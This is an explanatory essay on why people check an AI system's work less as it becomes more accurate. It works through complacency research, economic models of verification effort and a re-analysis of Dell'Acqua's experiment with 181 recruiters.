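# Declining user vigilance as AI accuracy rises and errors become rare

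## What it means to check a machine that is usually right

People tend to check an accurate machine's work less as its record improves, and they may then miss the errors that remain. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, raised this problem about autopilots and industrial plants decades before people used AI to draft letters. It now arises wherever people approve an AI system's output, such as code, X-ray readings or shortlists of job applicants. In one experiment, researchers gave 181 recruiters AI help of differing quality to test whether better help made them less careful.

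Suppose an accounts clerk checks the work of an AI system that enters the amount, account and due date from supplier invoices. The clerk compares each entry with a scan of the invoice and presses "approve". Four hundred entries in a row are right. The next invoice is for 1,480, but the system enters 1,840. The entry otherwise looks like the earlier ones, so the clerk approves it and the firm overpays by 360.

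### Counting the errors that get through

Four quantities describe how the clerk and the system do together:

- **AI accuracy** (*a*) is the share of cases in which the AI's own output is correct.
- **Catch rate** (*c*) is the share of the AI's errors that the person notices and corrects.
- **False correction rate** (*f*) is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person changes to wrong ones.
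- **Joint accuracy** is the share of final decisions that are correct after person and AI have both played their part.

A final decision can go wrong because the AI errs and the person fails to put it right, or because the AI is right and the person spoils it. Adding the two gives

joint error = (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*) + *a f*

and joint accuracy is one minus that.

Suppose the system reads 1,000 invoices with an accuracy of 90%, and the clerk has a catch rate of 70% and a false correction rate of 1%. The system gets 100 entries wrong. The clerk repairs 70 of them and misses 30. She also wrongly changes 9 of the 900 correct entries. So 39 wrong entries reach the ledger, compared with 100 without the clerk, for a joint error of 3.9%.

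If the firm then buys a system that is 98% accurate and the clerk's catch rate drops to 40%, she misses 12 of the 20 errors. At the same false correction rate, she also spoils about 10 good entries, leaving 22 errors in the ledger. She catches a much smaller share of the errors than before, yet far fewer get through. We can't tell from the identity whether she is trying less, because she may be looking just as hard while the better system leaves only the errors that are difficult to see. Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that people try less, that they catch a smaller share of errors, and that more errors get through in total, but evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

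The catch rate is also hard to measure at high accuracy, where it matters most. At 99% accuracy, a thousand outputs contain about ten errors, which is too few to conclude much from whether a reviewer caught four or seven. An office that records only corrections doesn't know how many errors there were in total.

### Vigilance, complacency and bias

Vigilance is the attention and effort a person puts into looking for errors. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection*, which concerns armoured vehicle crews, describes people as not well suited to monitoring for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep.

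The *vigilance decrement* is a narrower effect in which people become less likely to detect rare signals the longer they watch. It can also occur in a person watching a radar screen with no automation to trust.

*Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate and the stakes warrant, so that failures go unnoticed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) takes a three-part definition from earlier work: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some optimal or normative rate, and performance fails as a result. Complacency doesn't have to build up over a shift, but it does seem to require competing work. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the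 automated one for the operator's attention.

*Automation bias* means giving a machine's advice more weight than it deserves, either by following wrong advice or by missing problems the machine did not flag. People can show this bias even when they look closely.

Any of these could explain the 1,840. Perhaps the clerk was in her third hour and her attention had faded (vigilance decrement). Perhaps she had started opening only every fifth scan, because the system had been right so often and her inbox was full (complacency, if every fifth was too few). Or perhaps she saw both numbers and assumed the system had included a surcharge she did not know about (automation bias). Each would leave the same record, one approved entry with the wrong sum, which may be partly why popular accounts conflate the terms. An online glossary's entry on *Automation Complacency* lists "Vigilance decrement" as another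 name for it. Even specialists distinguish complacency from automation bias less sharply, and Parasuraman and Manzey set out to explain both with a single model of attention.

### When checking less is reasonable

Calling users complacent accuses them of checking too little, and a missed error alone does not prove that. Some researchers infer complacency only where an error has occurred, which Merritt and colleagues find somewhat circular because it makes an assumed outcome of complacency part of its definition. The alternative is to compare how much a person checked with how much checking the situation called for.

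How much checking is worthwhile depends on how many errors remain, how serious each one is, how skilled the checker is and what other work is waiting. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each invoice needs a little over eight hours to check 1,000. If the system is 90% accurate and the clerk catches 70% of its errors, the clerk makes 70 corrections in that time, or one every seven minutes. If the system is 99% accurate and the catch rate stays the same, the clerk makes seven, or one every 71 minutes. Spending a day to correct seven errors would be worthwhile if they were wrong drug doses, but not if they were misplaced commas.

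False corrections can further weaken the case for checking. Checking reduces total errors only while the share of entries corrected, (1 − *a*)*c*, is larger than the share spoiled, *a f*. In a batch of 1,000 entries at 99% accuracy, a clerk who catches seven of the ten errors but alters 1% of the correct entries spoils about ten, leaving 13 wrong entries instead of the 10 the unchecked system would have left. She would do better to change an entry only when she is sure, or to leave the routine ones alone.

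A more reliable machine does not necessarily warrant less attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best pattern of looking for people in a flight simulation who juggle several tasks, one of them automated. In its model, that pattern is the same however reliable the automation is. In data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently by the model's standard, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have had the opposite effect, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain the poor monitoring. Whether monitoring counts as complacent therefore depends heavily on the benchmark, but many studies of complacency have none and count a missed or late detection as complacency.

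### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a five-page paper about industrial process control, is the classic statement of the worry. Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and therefore automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

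Bainbridge argued that monitoring an automated system is close to impossible for a human operator. Laboratory studies going back to Mackworth in 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The system therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone must notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not effectively monitor a system that has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the operator cannot follow the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the firm installed it to do the job better than the operator, using more information at greater speed. The operator can only judge at some higher level whether the results look "acceptable", and if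 human judgement was not good enough for the original decisions, it is unclear how reliable that verdict is.

Taking over is harder than it was before automation, for several reasons. Manual skills decay without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process oscillate. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency. And operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

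Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their monitors had gained as manual operators, which the next generation of monitors would lack. The most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may therefore need the greatest investment in training people, which she called perhaps the final irony.

She ran no experiment for this paper but argued from other people's findings and from plants she knew of, including one where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Some of her argument applies better than the rest to reviewing AI output. The half-hour limit concerns displays on which almost nothing happens, whereas the accounts clerk has a new invoice to read every 30 seconds and sets her own pace. People do still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare,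 even while they are looking. The clerk also doesn't have to steady a chemical reactor within seconds. The points about losing practice and about judging results as merely acceptable do carry over. The second applies, for example, to people who have to approve several thousand lines of code that an AI wrote in an afternoon.

In a later thought experiment, Arbital's *Valley of Dangerous Complacency* describes a car that makes the correct decision 99.99% of the time, so that the driver must grab the wheel on one day in a hundred to avoid a crash. Monitoring the car would feel unrewarding, the driver would become less vigilant and lose driving skill, and after a couple of months the car would crash. The scenario is not based on measurements, but it shows how both problems in Bainbridge's argument, declining vigilance and declining skill, can affect the same driver at once.

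### How often AI is wrong now

The best AI systems now make few mistakes on ordinary questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five most reliable models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. These scores understate their accuracy on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of a panel of slightly older models had got wrong. People working alone without tools answered 91% of a core set of the same questions correctly, so a person reviewing these answers would often be less accurate than the model.

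The models were less reliable than their accuracy on a single try suggests. The questions come in families of four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model answered all four correctly on four runs each, which requires sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models on a single try became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, while GPT-6.2 Astra fell from 97.8% to 92.4%.

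The failures were also hard for a reviewer to predict or notice. A model that failed one question was only slightly more likely to fail very similar ones, so spot-checking a few similar cases reveals little about the next one. In about 40% of the failures, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, like the clerk's 1,840. The wording usually gave no warning either. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 7% of their failures, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%.

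Error rates are higher where facts change or are obscure. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test that the start-up Oumi ran for the New York Times, using 4,326 searches from a standard set of factual questions. The AI summaries above Google's search results were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after a change of model. Google said the study had "serious holes". Correct answers were also harder to check after the upgrade, with 56% of them impossible to verify from the linked sources, up from 37%.

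In October 2026, researchers found that 13.9% of seven chatbots' answers to practical questions about voting in the American midterm elections were outdated or inaccurate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises a report by the broadcaster NPR. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Accuracy depended more on the product than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, though Anthropic and OpenAI dispute parts of the findings. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It found many reliable answers, but also old figures presented as current and some answers that changed from day to day.

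If errors are independent, a person reviewing a system with accuracy *a* sees on average *a*/(1 − *a*) correct outputs before a wrong one. That is about six for the voting questions, ten for the search summaries and 44 for the best model on a single try in *Humanity's First Exam*. The clerk's run of four hundred corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.75%. At 30 seconds an invoice, she works for more than three hours between errors.

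## Why a more accurate AI gives people less reason to check

At every invoice the clerk has to decide whether opening the scan is worth half a minute. When errors come three hours apart, the honest answer may be no. Economists treat this as a comparison between what a check is likely to gain and what it costs. Checking a case pays if

(1 − *a*) × *c* × *L* > *C*

Here *a* and *c* are AI accuracy and the catch rate, as before, *L* is the loss an error would cause, and capital *C* is the cost of checking. If the person checking sometimes spoils correct entries, the left-hand side is smaller by *a f L*.

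Suppose the clerk's time costs 24 an hour, so a half-minute check costs 0.20, and a wrong entry costs the firm 10 on average. If the clerk catches 70% of errors, checking an entry from a 90% accurate system saves 0.70 on average, more than three times the cost of the check. With a 98% accurate system, it saves 0.14, which is less than the check costs. The break-even point is an accuracy of about 97.1%. Above that, even an alert clerk who doesn't trust the system too much has reason to stop checking.

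The result depends heavily on *L*, which differs between the firm and the clerk. If the typical error were the overpayment of 360, the firm would want the clerk to keep checking until the system was 99.92% accurate. But she doesn't lose the 360 herself. If the trouble and embarrassment of missing an error are equivalent to losing 10, she still has reason to stop at 97.1%. Between those two accuracies, the firm wants checks that she has no reason to make.

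*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses how much effort to put into checking. The benefit is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that this much effort reveals the error, times the worker's net gain from redoing the task. Each additional bit of effort adds less to the chance of finding an error and is more burdensome. As the AI improves, the best amount of effort therefore shrinks, and for some workers it reaches zero. In the versions of the model the paper uses, the skill a worker needs for any checking to be worthwhile is inversely proportional to the AI's error rate. An increase in accuracy from 65% to 95% raises the required skill sevenfold.

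### Dell'Acqua's model

*Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) presents a small model in which a better AI can lead to more errors in total, which the preceding discussion does not show.

A recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good or poor, and an AI gives the candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. Scores follow the density *k s*^(*k*−1) among good candidates and its mirror image, *k*(1 − *s*)^(*k*−1), among poor ones. The number *k* is the AI's precision. (The paper calls it *a*, which could be confused with AI accuracy.) At *k* = 1 both densities are flat, so the score carries no information. At *k* = 2 a score of 0.9 is nine times as common among good candidates as among poor ones. As *k* grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and poor candidates' near 0.

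The recruiter turns the score into a probability with Bayes' rule. If a share *p* of all candidates are good, the probability that this one is good is

*P* = *p s*^(*k*−1) / [*p s*^(*k*−1) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)^(*k*−1)]

If there are equal numbers of good and poor candidates, a candidate the AI scores at 0.9 has a 90% chance of being good at *k* = 2 and an almost 99% chance at *k* = 3, when the AI is more precise.

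The recruiter can then follow the AI or make an effort. Effort guarantees the right decision but reduces the payoff by *C*, which lies between 0 and 1/2. Since a right decision is worth 1, effort yields 1 − *C*, while following the AI yields *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. This is the same rule as for checking, with a catch rate of 100% and a loss of 1.

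Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that a more precise AI can make the joint decisions of recruiter and AI less accurate. In the proof, the recruiter is always right with a useless AI, because they make an effort every time, and with a perfect AI, which they always follow without effort. For any AI in between, some scores are extreme enough that the recruiter follows them without effort, and a few of those are wrong. As the AI becomes more precise, accuracy must therefore fall below 100% before returning to it. (The accuracy formula printed in the proof has *P* where it needs 1 − *P*, but this doesn't affect the argument.) The proof doesn't give the size of the fall or the level of AI precision at which it happens.

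Suppose half the candidates are good and *C* is 0.2, so the recruiter follows the AI whenever it is more than 80% sure. The AI alone is right in 1 − 2^(−*k*) of cases. The recruiter doesn't check candidates who score below *s*\* = 1/(1 + 4^(1/(*k*−1))) or above 1 − *s*\*, and the team errs in (*s*\*)^*k* of cases. At *k* = 2, *s*\* is 0.2 and the team is wrong 4% of the time.

| Precision *k* | AI alone right | Cases the recruiter checks | AI's errors caught | Team right | Recruiter's payoff after effort |
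|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 96% | 98.6% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 84% | 96.0% | 0.84 |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 76% | 95.7% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 70% | 96.3% | 0.91 |
| 4 | 94% | 12% | 64% | 97.8% | 0.95 |

The recruiter's effort and catch rate both fall as the AI in the table gets more accurate, although she never misses an error when she looks. Total errors rise at first and then fall. Per thousand candidates, there are 14 wrong decisions with the 65% AI, 40 with the 75% AI and 43 with the 82% AI, but fewer than 40 with the 87.5% AI. The total for the 65% AI is so low only because the recruiter has to examine nine candidates in ten.

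The errors come from a sudden drop in accuracy at the cutoff, where the recruiter stops checking. When the AI is 79% confident, she checks and the decision is certain to be right, but when it is 81% confident, she doesn't check and the decision is right 81% of the time. A more precise AI puts more candidates above the cutoff, but it also raises the confidence of those verdicts. Whether the team gains or loses depends on which effect is larger.

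### If effort can fail

Recruiters who try hard still misjudge some candidates. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is a simplification to assume effort always leads to the right judgment, and says that with imperfect effort the curve would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped, but the core tension would remain. That seems right, but the change matters more than Dell'Acqua suggests.

Suppose effort leads to the right decision 90% of the time, whatever the AI's score. With the same effort penalty of 0.2, the recruiter makes an effort only when the AI is less than 70% sure. She is right 90% of the time with no AI. With the five AIs in the table, the team is right 86.7%, 87.0%, 89.6%, 92.2% and 95.9% of the time, so accuracy no longer dips between the 75% and the 82% AI. A poor AI still does harm, because the recruiter relies on it for decisions she would make better herself. The team only gets back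 to 90% once the AI alone reaches about 83%, and every improvement past that point helps. This is a reason not to give people an AI that is clearly worse than they are, but a rather weak reason to hold back a good one.

The paper's second theorem, that distrust of algorithms makes the team more accurate, also depends on the assumption that human effort is infallible. A recruiter who has the 82% AI but believes it is the 75% one checks 55% of candidates instead of 39%, and the team is right 98.2% of the time instead of 95.7%. Her own payoff falls slightly, from 0.88 to 0.87, because she works harder than she would want to if she knew the AI's true accuracy. Distrust can't hurt accuracy if extra effort never spoils a decision, and Dell'Acqua points out that the model rules out a person overriding an AI that is more likely to be right. If effort is right only 90% of the time, mild distrust still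 helps because it leads the recruiter to check cases where the AI's confidence is below 90%, but strong distrust can lower accuracy. A recruiter who thinks the 94% AI is useless and judges every candidate herself is right 90% of the time, when she could have been right 95.9% of the time.

The model may also understate the dip because it assumes the recruiter sees how sure the AI is about each candidate and can save her effort for the doubtful ones. Many AI products give users little idea of how sure the AI is. Kelly and colleagues found that wrong answers usually contained no warning in their wording. If the recruiter knows only the AI's overall accuracy, she has to treat all candidates alike. At *C* = 0.2, with infallible effort, she checks everyone when the AI is 75% accurate and nobody when it is 82% accurate, so the team's accuracy falls from 100% to 82%. Even with effort that is right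 90% of the time, replacing a 65% accurate AI with a 75% accurate one lowers the team's accuracy from 90% to 75%. I expect real cases to fall between these results and those in the table, since people usually have some sense of which outputs look odd.

*Human and Machine* reaches a more optimistic result from a different model. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024) assume "rational inattention", meaning that people can learn as much or as little as they like, but learning more takes more mental effort. Machine input then always improves overall accuracy, though it can make one kind of error, such as false positives, more common. It can also increase effort, and does so when people are most stretched, for instance by time pressure or multitasking. The result probably differs from Dell'Acqua's because of the sudden drop at the cutoff in his model. A person who can adjust her attention by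 degrees has no reason to jump from certainty to 81%. She would settle for being fairly sure, and would stop looking once the AI alone made her about that sure.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), 1,501 people judged whether statements were true, with an AI's estimate of the probability next to each one. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it put the chances at fifty-fifty. Effort therefore changed in the direction the models predict, but it didn't stop at a cutoff. In a second stage, showing the estimates instead of withholding them raised accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%, so the information helped more than the lost effort hurt. This stage compared some AI information with none, not a better AI with a worse one. When the AI was confident, participants would have done better to follow it. They lost accuracy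 by overrating their own judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had stopped paying attention.

### Who bears the loss

The last column of the table rises throughout, even where the team gets worse, because a person who gets better information and is free to ignore it can't end up worse off by her own standards. When the AI's accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the recruiter accepts three more wrong decisions per thousand and saves herself about 209 careful assessments. At *C* = 0.2, those saved assessments are worth 42 right decisions to her, far more than the three she loses.

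The loss therefore falls on whoever bears the errors but not the effort, which could be the employer or a good candidate who never gets a call. If the employer can turn the saved effort into shorter hours or other useful work, it gains from the better AI too. If it pays for the same hour regardless and cares only about right decisions, it loses. In Dell'Acqua's model, such an employer would do best to remove the AI, because unaided recruiters are always right. This result, too, depends heavily on the model's assumption of certainty.

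Huang and colleagues model the worker's interests separately from the institution's. In their model, access to AI never lowers the worker's payoff, but it can lower the institution's, because workers who are poor at verifying delegate too much. A more capable AI can enlarge this group by leading people who used to do the task themselves to delegate it. To show how to fit the model to data, they use one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI. With AI, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third and the share of fully correct diagnoses fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. This fits the model, but a difference of 15 correct cases instead of 17 for one person could easily be chance.

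Paying people for accuracy would make them share the loss from errors, but the payment needed to keep them checking rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Suppose the clerk gets a payment *R* for each correct entry. Looking harder changes the outcome only when the system is wrong, which happens on a fraction 1 − *a* of entries, so her incentive to look is only (1 − *a*)*R*. If her catch rate equals her effort *e*, and effort costs her *e*²/2, keeping the catch rate at 50% requires *R* = 0.5/(1 − *a*). That is 5 at 90% accuracy and 50 at 99%, and she would collect it on nearly every entry, including all those the system got right without her.

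Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove this in general for payments that rise linearly with accuracy. To sustain any given effort, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/(1 − *a*). More complex rules, such as a bonus for a whole batch, also require growing payments, but the paper proves a much looser bound for them. If the worker values money in proportion to its amount, this bound grows only with the logarithm of 1/(1 − *a*). Going from 90% to 99.9% accuracy therefore triples it, while the bound for linear payments rises a hundredfold. Both results assume that the employer pays only on observed accuracy and can't learn about effort in some other way, such as by planting errors.

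Yin and colleagues build on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, Wharton School professors who call the problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying a better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting its failures, or choosing a less reliable one. The article also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. This fits the comparison between the two recruiters, where the one who could see the AI's confidence lost far less than the one who couldn't.

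### Giving the person the final say

An employer who can't pay for effort can still change who makes the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 model of authority in firms. An employer must choose one of several projects that look alike at first. One is best for the employer, another is best for the employee, and choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. The AI finds out which is which with probability *E*, and recommends the one that is best for the employer. The employee finds out with probability *e*, and can raise *e* only by working harder.

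If the AI has the final say, the employee's research matters only when the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If the employee has the final say, her research always matters, because it lets her pick her own favourite over the AI's. Suppose her favourite is worth *b* to her and the employer's favourite is worth *βb*. The benefit of a little more research is then (1 − *E*)*b* when the AI decides and (1 − *Eβ*)*b* when she does. Since *β* is at most 1, she works at least as hard when she has authority. In both cases she works less as the AI gets better, because having its pick as a backstop makes her own research less valuable.

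Giving the worker authority has a drawback for the employer, because she uses it to choose the project she likes. Suppose the employer's favourite project is worth 1 to the employer, *b* is 0.8, *β* is 0.5, the AI's chance *E* of finding the answer is 0.5, and effort *e* lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. She then finds the answer 60% of the time if she decides and 40% of the time if the AI does. If her favourite project is worth 0.9 to the employer, the employer can expect 0.74 if she decides and 0.68 if the AI does. If it is worth only 0.6, the employer does better with the AI deciding, expecting 0.62 rather than 0.56. Once the AI's chance of finding the answer is at least as high as the value of her favourite project to the employer, the AI should decide, however hard she would work if she had authority.

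Athey and colleagues then show that an employer might prefer a weaker AI than it could have, even if employer and employee want exactly the same thing. In their example, *b* is 1, effort costs *e*²/2 and the AI makes the final decision, so the employer's payoff is *E* + (1 − *E*)². The payoff is 1 with no AI, falls to 0.75 with an AI that succeeds half the time, and returns to 1 only when the AI is perfect. This is the same U-shape as Dell'Acqua's, and it has the same weakness, because the unaided employee chooses full effort and never fails. If *b* is 0.5, so that she would find the answer only half the time on her own, the payoff becomes *E* + (1 − *E*)²/2, which rises with every improvement in the AI. This fits the paper's general result that the employer always wants the better AI if effort doesn't respond too strongly to it, or if the employee's goals are far enough from the employer's.

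When the employee has the final say, an AI biased toward projects she dislikes makes her work harder, because she wants to avoid having to fall back on its recommendations. Athey and colleagues call this "antagonistic AI" and find that an employer may prefer it if the bad recommendations hurt the employee sufficiently more than they hurt the employer. When the AI has the final say, the same bias doesn't increase her effort, because she still gets to choose only when the AI has found nothing.

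## The experiment with 181 recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his model on 181 professional recruiters, giving some a better AI than others. Recruiters with a weaker AI spent longer on each application. It is much less clear whether they also made better decisions, and some of the figures are hard to reconcile with one another. Popular writers still often cite the experiment as proof that a good AI makes people careless and leads to worse decisions.

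### The task and the four groups

The recruiters were freelancers on an online platform, mostly based in the United States, with at least a year's experience in recruitment. Dell'Acqua paid each for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged $40.25, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They believed a consultancy wanted help with the many job applications a large organisation had received.

Each recruiter saw 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time. The screen showed the candidate's name and buttons that opened sections of the CV, such as education. Recruiters decided whether to call each candidate for an interview, with no limit on how many they could call, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their instructions were to consider only mathematical ability.

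Dell'Acqua built the applications from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which includes a mathematics test. A decision counted as right if the recruiter called someone who scored above a certain threshold on the test or turned down someone who scored below it. Hiring decisions are usually difficult to mark this way because employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

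Dell'Acqua assigned the recruiters at random to four groups:

- The first group had no AI.
- The second had an AI that was right about 75% of the time.
- The third had an AI that was right about 85% of the time.
- The fourth had a "perfect" AI, which simply reported whether the candidate's real test score was above the threshold.

The 75% and 85% AIs came from an earlier experiment in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of those programs, and the 75% AI combined two middling ones. Recruiters read their AI's accuracy in their instructions, where the perfect AI was described as "more than 99%" accurate.

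Recruiters practised on the first 12 applications, four without AI and eight with it, and found out after each one whether they had been right. The remaining 32 counted towards the results, and recruiters got no feedback on them. Eight applications gave recruiters little experience with the AI. If its errors fell at random, about 27% of the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI never saw it make a mistake during practice, compared with 10% of those with the 75% accurate AI.

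Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check, which left 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. Dropping inattentive people from a study of inattention is a little awkward, but they came evenly from the four groups, and he reports consistent results with them included. Only 81 of the remaining recruiters had the 75% or the 85% accurate AI, so the experiment's best-known comparison depends on about 40 people per group.

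### Accuracy and effort

The figures below take the average for recruiters without AI and add the difference that Dell'Acqua estimated for each kind of AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
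| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI were right one percentage point more often than recruiters with the 85% AI. Over 32 applications, that is about one extra right decision for every three recruiters. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.52). The data are compatible with the 85% AI group being anywhere from about four points worse to about two points better.

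A direct comparison between the group with the 75% AI and the group with the 85% AI found no clear difference. Compared with having no AI, the gain of 3.1 points from the 75% AI is statistically significant and the gain of 2.1 points from the 85% AI isn't, but this doesn't show that the 75% AI helped more.

The case for the weaker AI therefore depends on the confidence-weighted score. As confidence rises, the score for a right decision goes from 6 up to 10, and the score for a wrong one goes from 5 down to 1. On this scale, the 75% AI group was ahead by 0.21 points (p = 0.06 or 0.05, depending on whether the analysis adjusts for experience and initial accuracy).

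A higher score doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The unaided recruiters' average of 7.08 is what they would get if they were right 72.3% of the time and "very confident" (4 out of 5) about every decision. At that level of confidence, a right decision scores 9 and a wrong one scores 2, so the one-percentage-point difference in right decisions accounts for only 0.07 of the 0.21-point difference in scores. The rest has to come from the confidence ratings. People who are right three-quarters of the time gain half a point by rating every decision one step more confidently. If the recruiters with the 75% AI felt about a quarter of a step more confident, perhaps because they had looked for longer, that would account for the rest even if none of their decisions changed. They may instead have become better at telling which of their decisions were doubtful, which would be a real improvement.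 Dell'Acqua doesn't report confidence separately, so we can't tell which happened.

The result for time is much stronger. Recruiters with the 75% AI spent ten seconds (50%) longer on each application than recruiters with no AI. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent about a second and a half less than those with no AI, but that difference is well within chance, and the true change could be anything from about five seconds less to two seconds more. The weaker AI therefore made people take longer, but there's no good evidence that the better AI made them take less time than having no AI, so "falling asleep at the wheel" is a rather misleading name for this result.

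The formal model doesn't predict this result either, since a recruiter in the model works hardest when she has no AI. The rational inattention model of Boyacı and colleagues fits the result better because it allows machine input to increase effort.

It's also unclear what the recruiters did with the extra ten seconds. Every group clicked about eight times per application, with no significant differences, so the recruiters don't seem to have used the time to open much more of the CV. They may have thought harder about the same information or weighed it against the AI's advice. Some may have looked away from the screen. Nobody was short of time, since an hour allows about 80 seconds per application and the unaided recruiters used a quarter of that.

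Recruiters with the perfect AI also stayed attentive. They had been told it was more than 99% accurate, but they still spent 19 seconds and made eight clicks on each application. They overruled the AI 15% of the time and were wrong every time.

In the abstract, Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, but his tables show about the same improvement in all three groups. Between the first and second halves of the scored applications, the share of right decisions rose from 74.2% to 76.9% with the 75% AI, from 72.8% to 76.3% with the 85% AI and from 70.9% to 73.8% with no AI. The extra time that recruiters took with the 75% AI shrank from 12.5 seconds to 7.8 over the same period. That group spent about 16 minutes on the scored applications, so it is hard to say whether any of the extra care would last through a working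 week.

### How many of the AI's errors they caught

Dell'Acqua doesn't report catch rates, but readers should be able to work them out from the AI's accuracy, the recruiters' accuracy and the share of decisions that followed the AI.

Take 100 applications with the 75% AI. The recruiters followed it on 53.1 of them, overruled it on 46.9 and made 75.4 right decisions. Let *x* be the number of AI errors they caught. Since the only choices are to call the candidate or not, overruling a wrong recommendation always gives the right answer, and overruling a correct one always gives a wrong answer. So the recruiters made 75.4 − *x* right decisions by following the AI and 46.9 − *x* wrong decisions by overruling it. These are the cases in which the AI was right, and there were 75 of them:

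(75.4 − *x*) + (46.9 − *x*) = 75

This gives *x* = 23.65. The AI made 25 errors, so the recruiters caught about 95% of them. With the 85% AI, the recruiters overruled 26.1 recommendations and made 74.4 right decisions. They therefore caught 7.75 of its 15 errors, or about 52%.

The 95% is hard to believe, although a fall from there to 52% would be a dramatic loss of vigilance. Recruiters working alone judged 72.3% of applications correctly. To reach 95%, recruiters with the AI would have had to be nearly infallible on the applications it got wrong. According to their instructions, these were close calls, where people would presumably do worse than usual. They would also have had to overrule 31% of the AI's correct recommendations, and so do slightly worse than unaided recruiters on the applications that were easier for the AI.

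The 53% rate at which recruiters followed the 75% AI's advice looks too low to be right. Recruiters who never saw the advice would still agree with it about 61% of the time by coincidence if they and the AI made mistakes independently, and more often if the same applications misled both.

With the perfect AI, the following rate and the accuracy are almost identical (84.9% and 84.8%), as they should be if following means simple agreement, though Dell'Acqua may have measured it differently. Alternatively, the weaker AI may have been right less than 75% of the time on the scored applications. If it was right 65% of the time, the catch rate falls to 82%. Small errors in the inputs also matter a lot, because each percentage point in the following rate moves the catch rate in this group by two points. Dell'Acqua must have both the AI's recommendation and the right answer for every application,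 so publishing one more table could settle the question.

I still guess the recruiters caught a larger share of the 75% AI's errors, partly because a weaker AI probably makes some mistakes that are easy to spot. But we can't reliably estimate the difference from this experiment.

We can be more confident about where the mistakes with the 85% AI came from. The recruiters made 25.6 wrong decisions per hundred. On the calculation above, about 7 of these were AI errors they let through, and about 18 were correct recommendations they overruled. Even without using the rates at which recruiters followed the AI, we know that at least 10 of the wrong decisions came from overruling correct recommendations, because the AI made only 15 errors for them to miss. A recruiter who always followed the AI would have made 15 wrong decisions per hundred.

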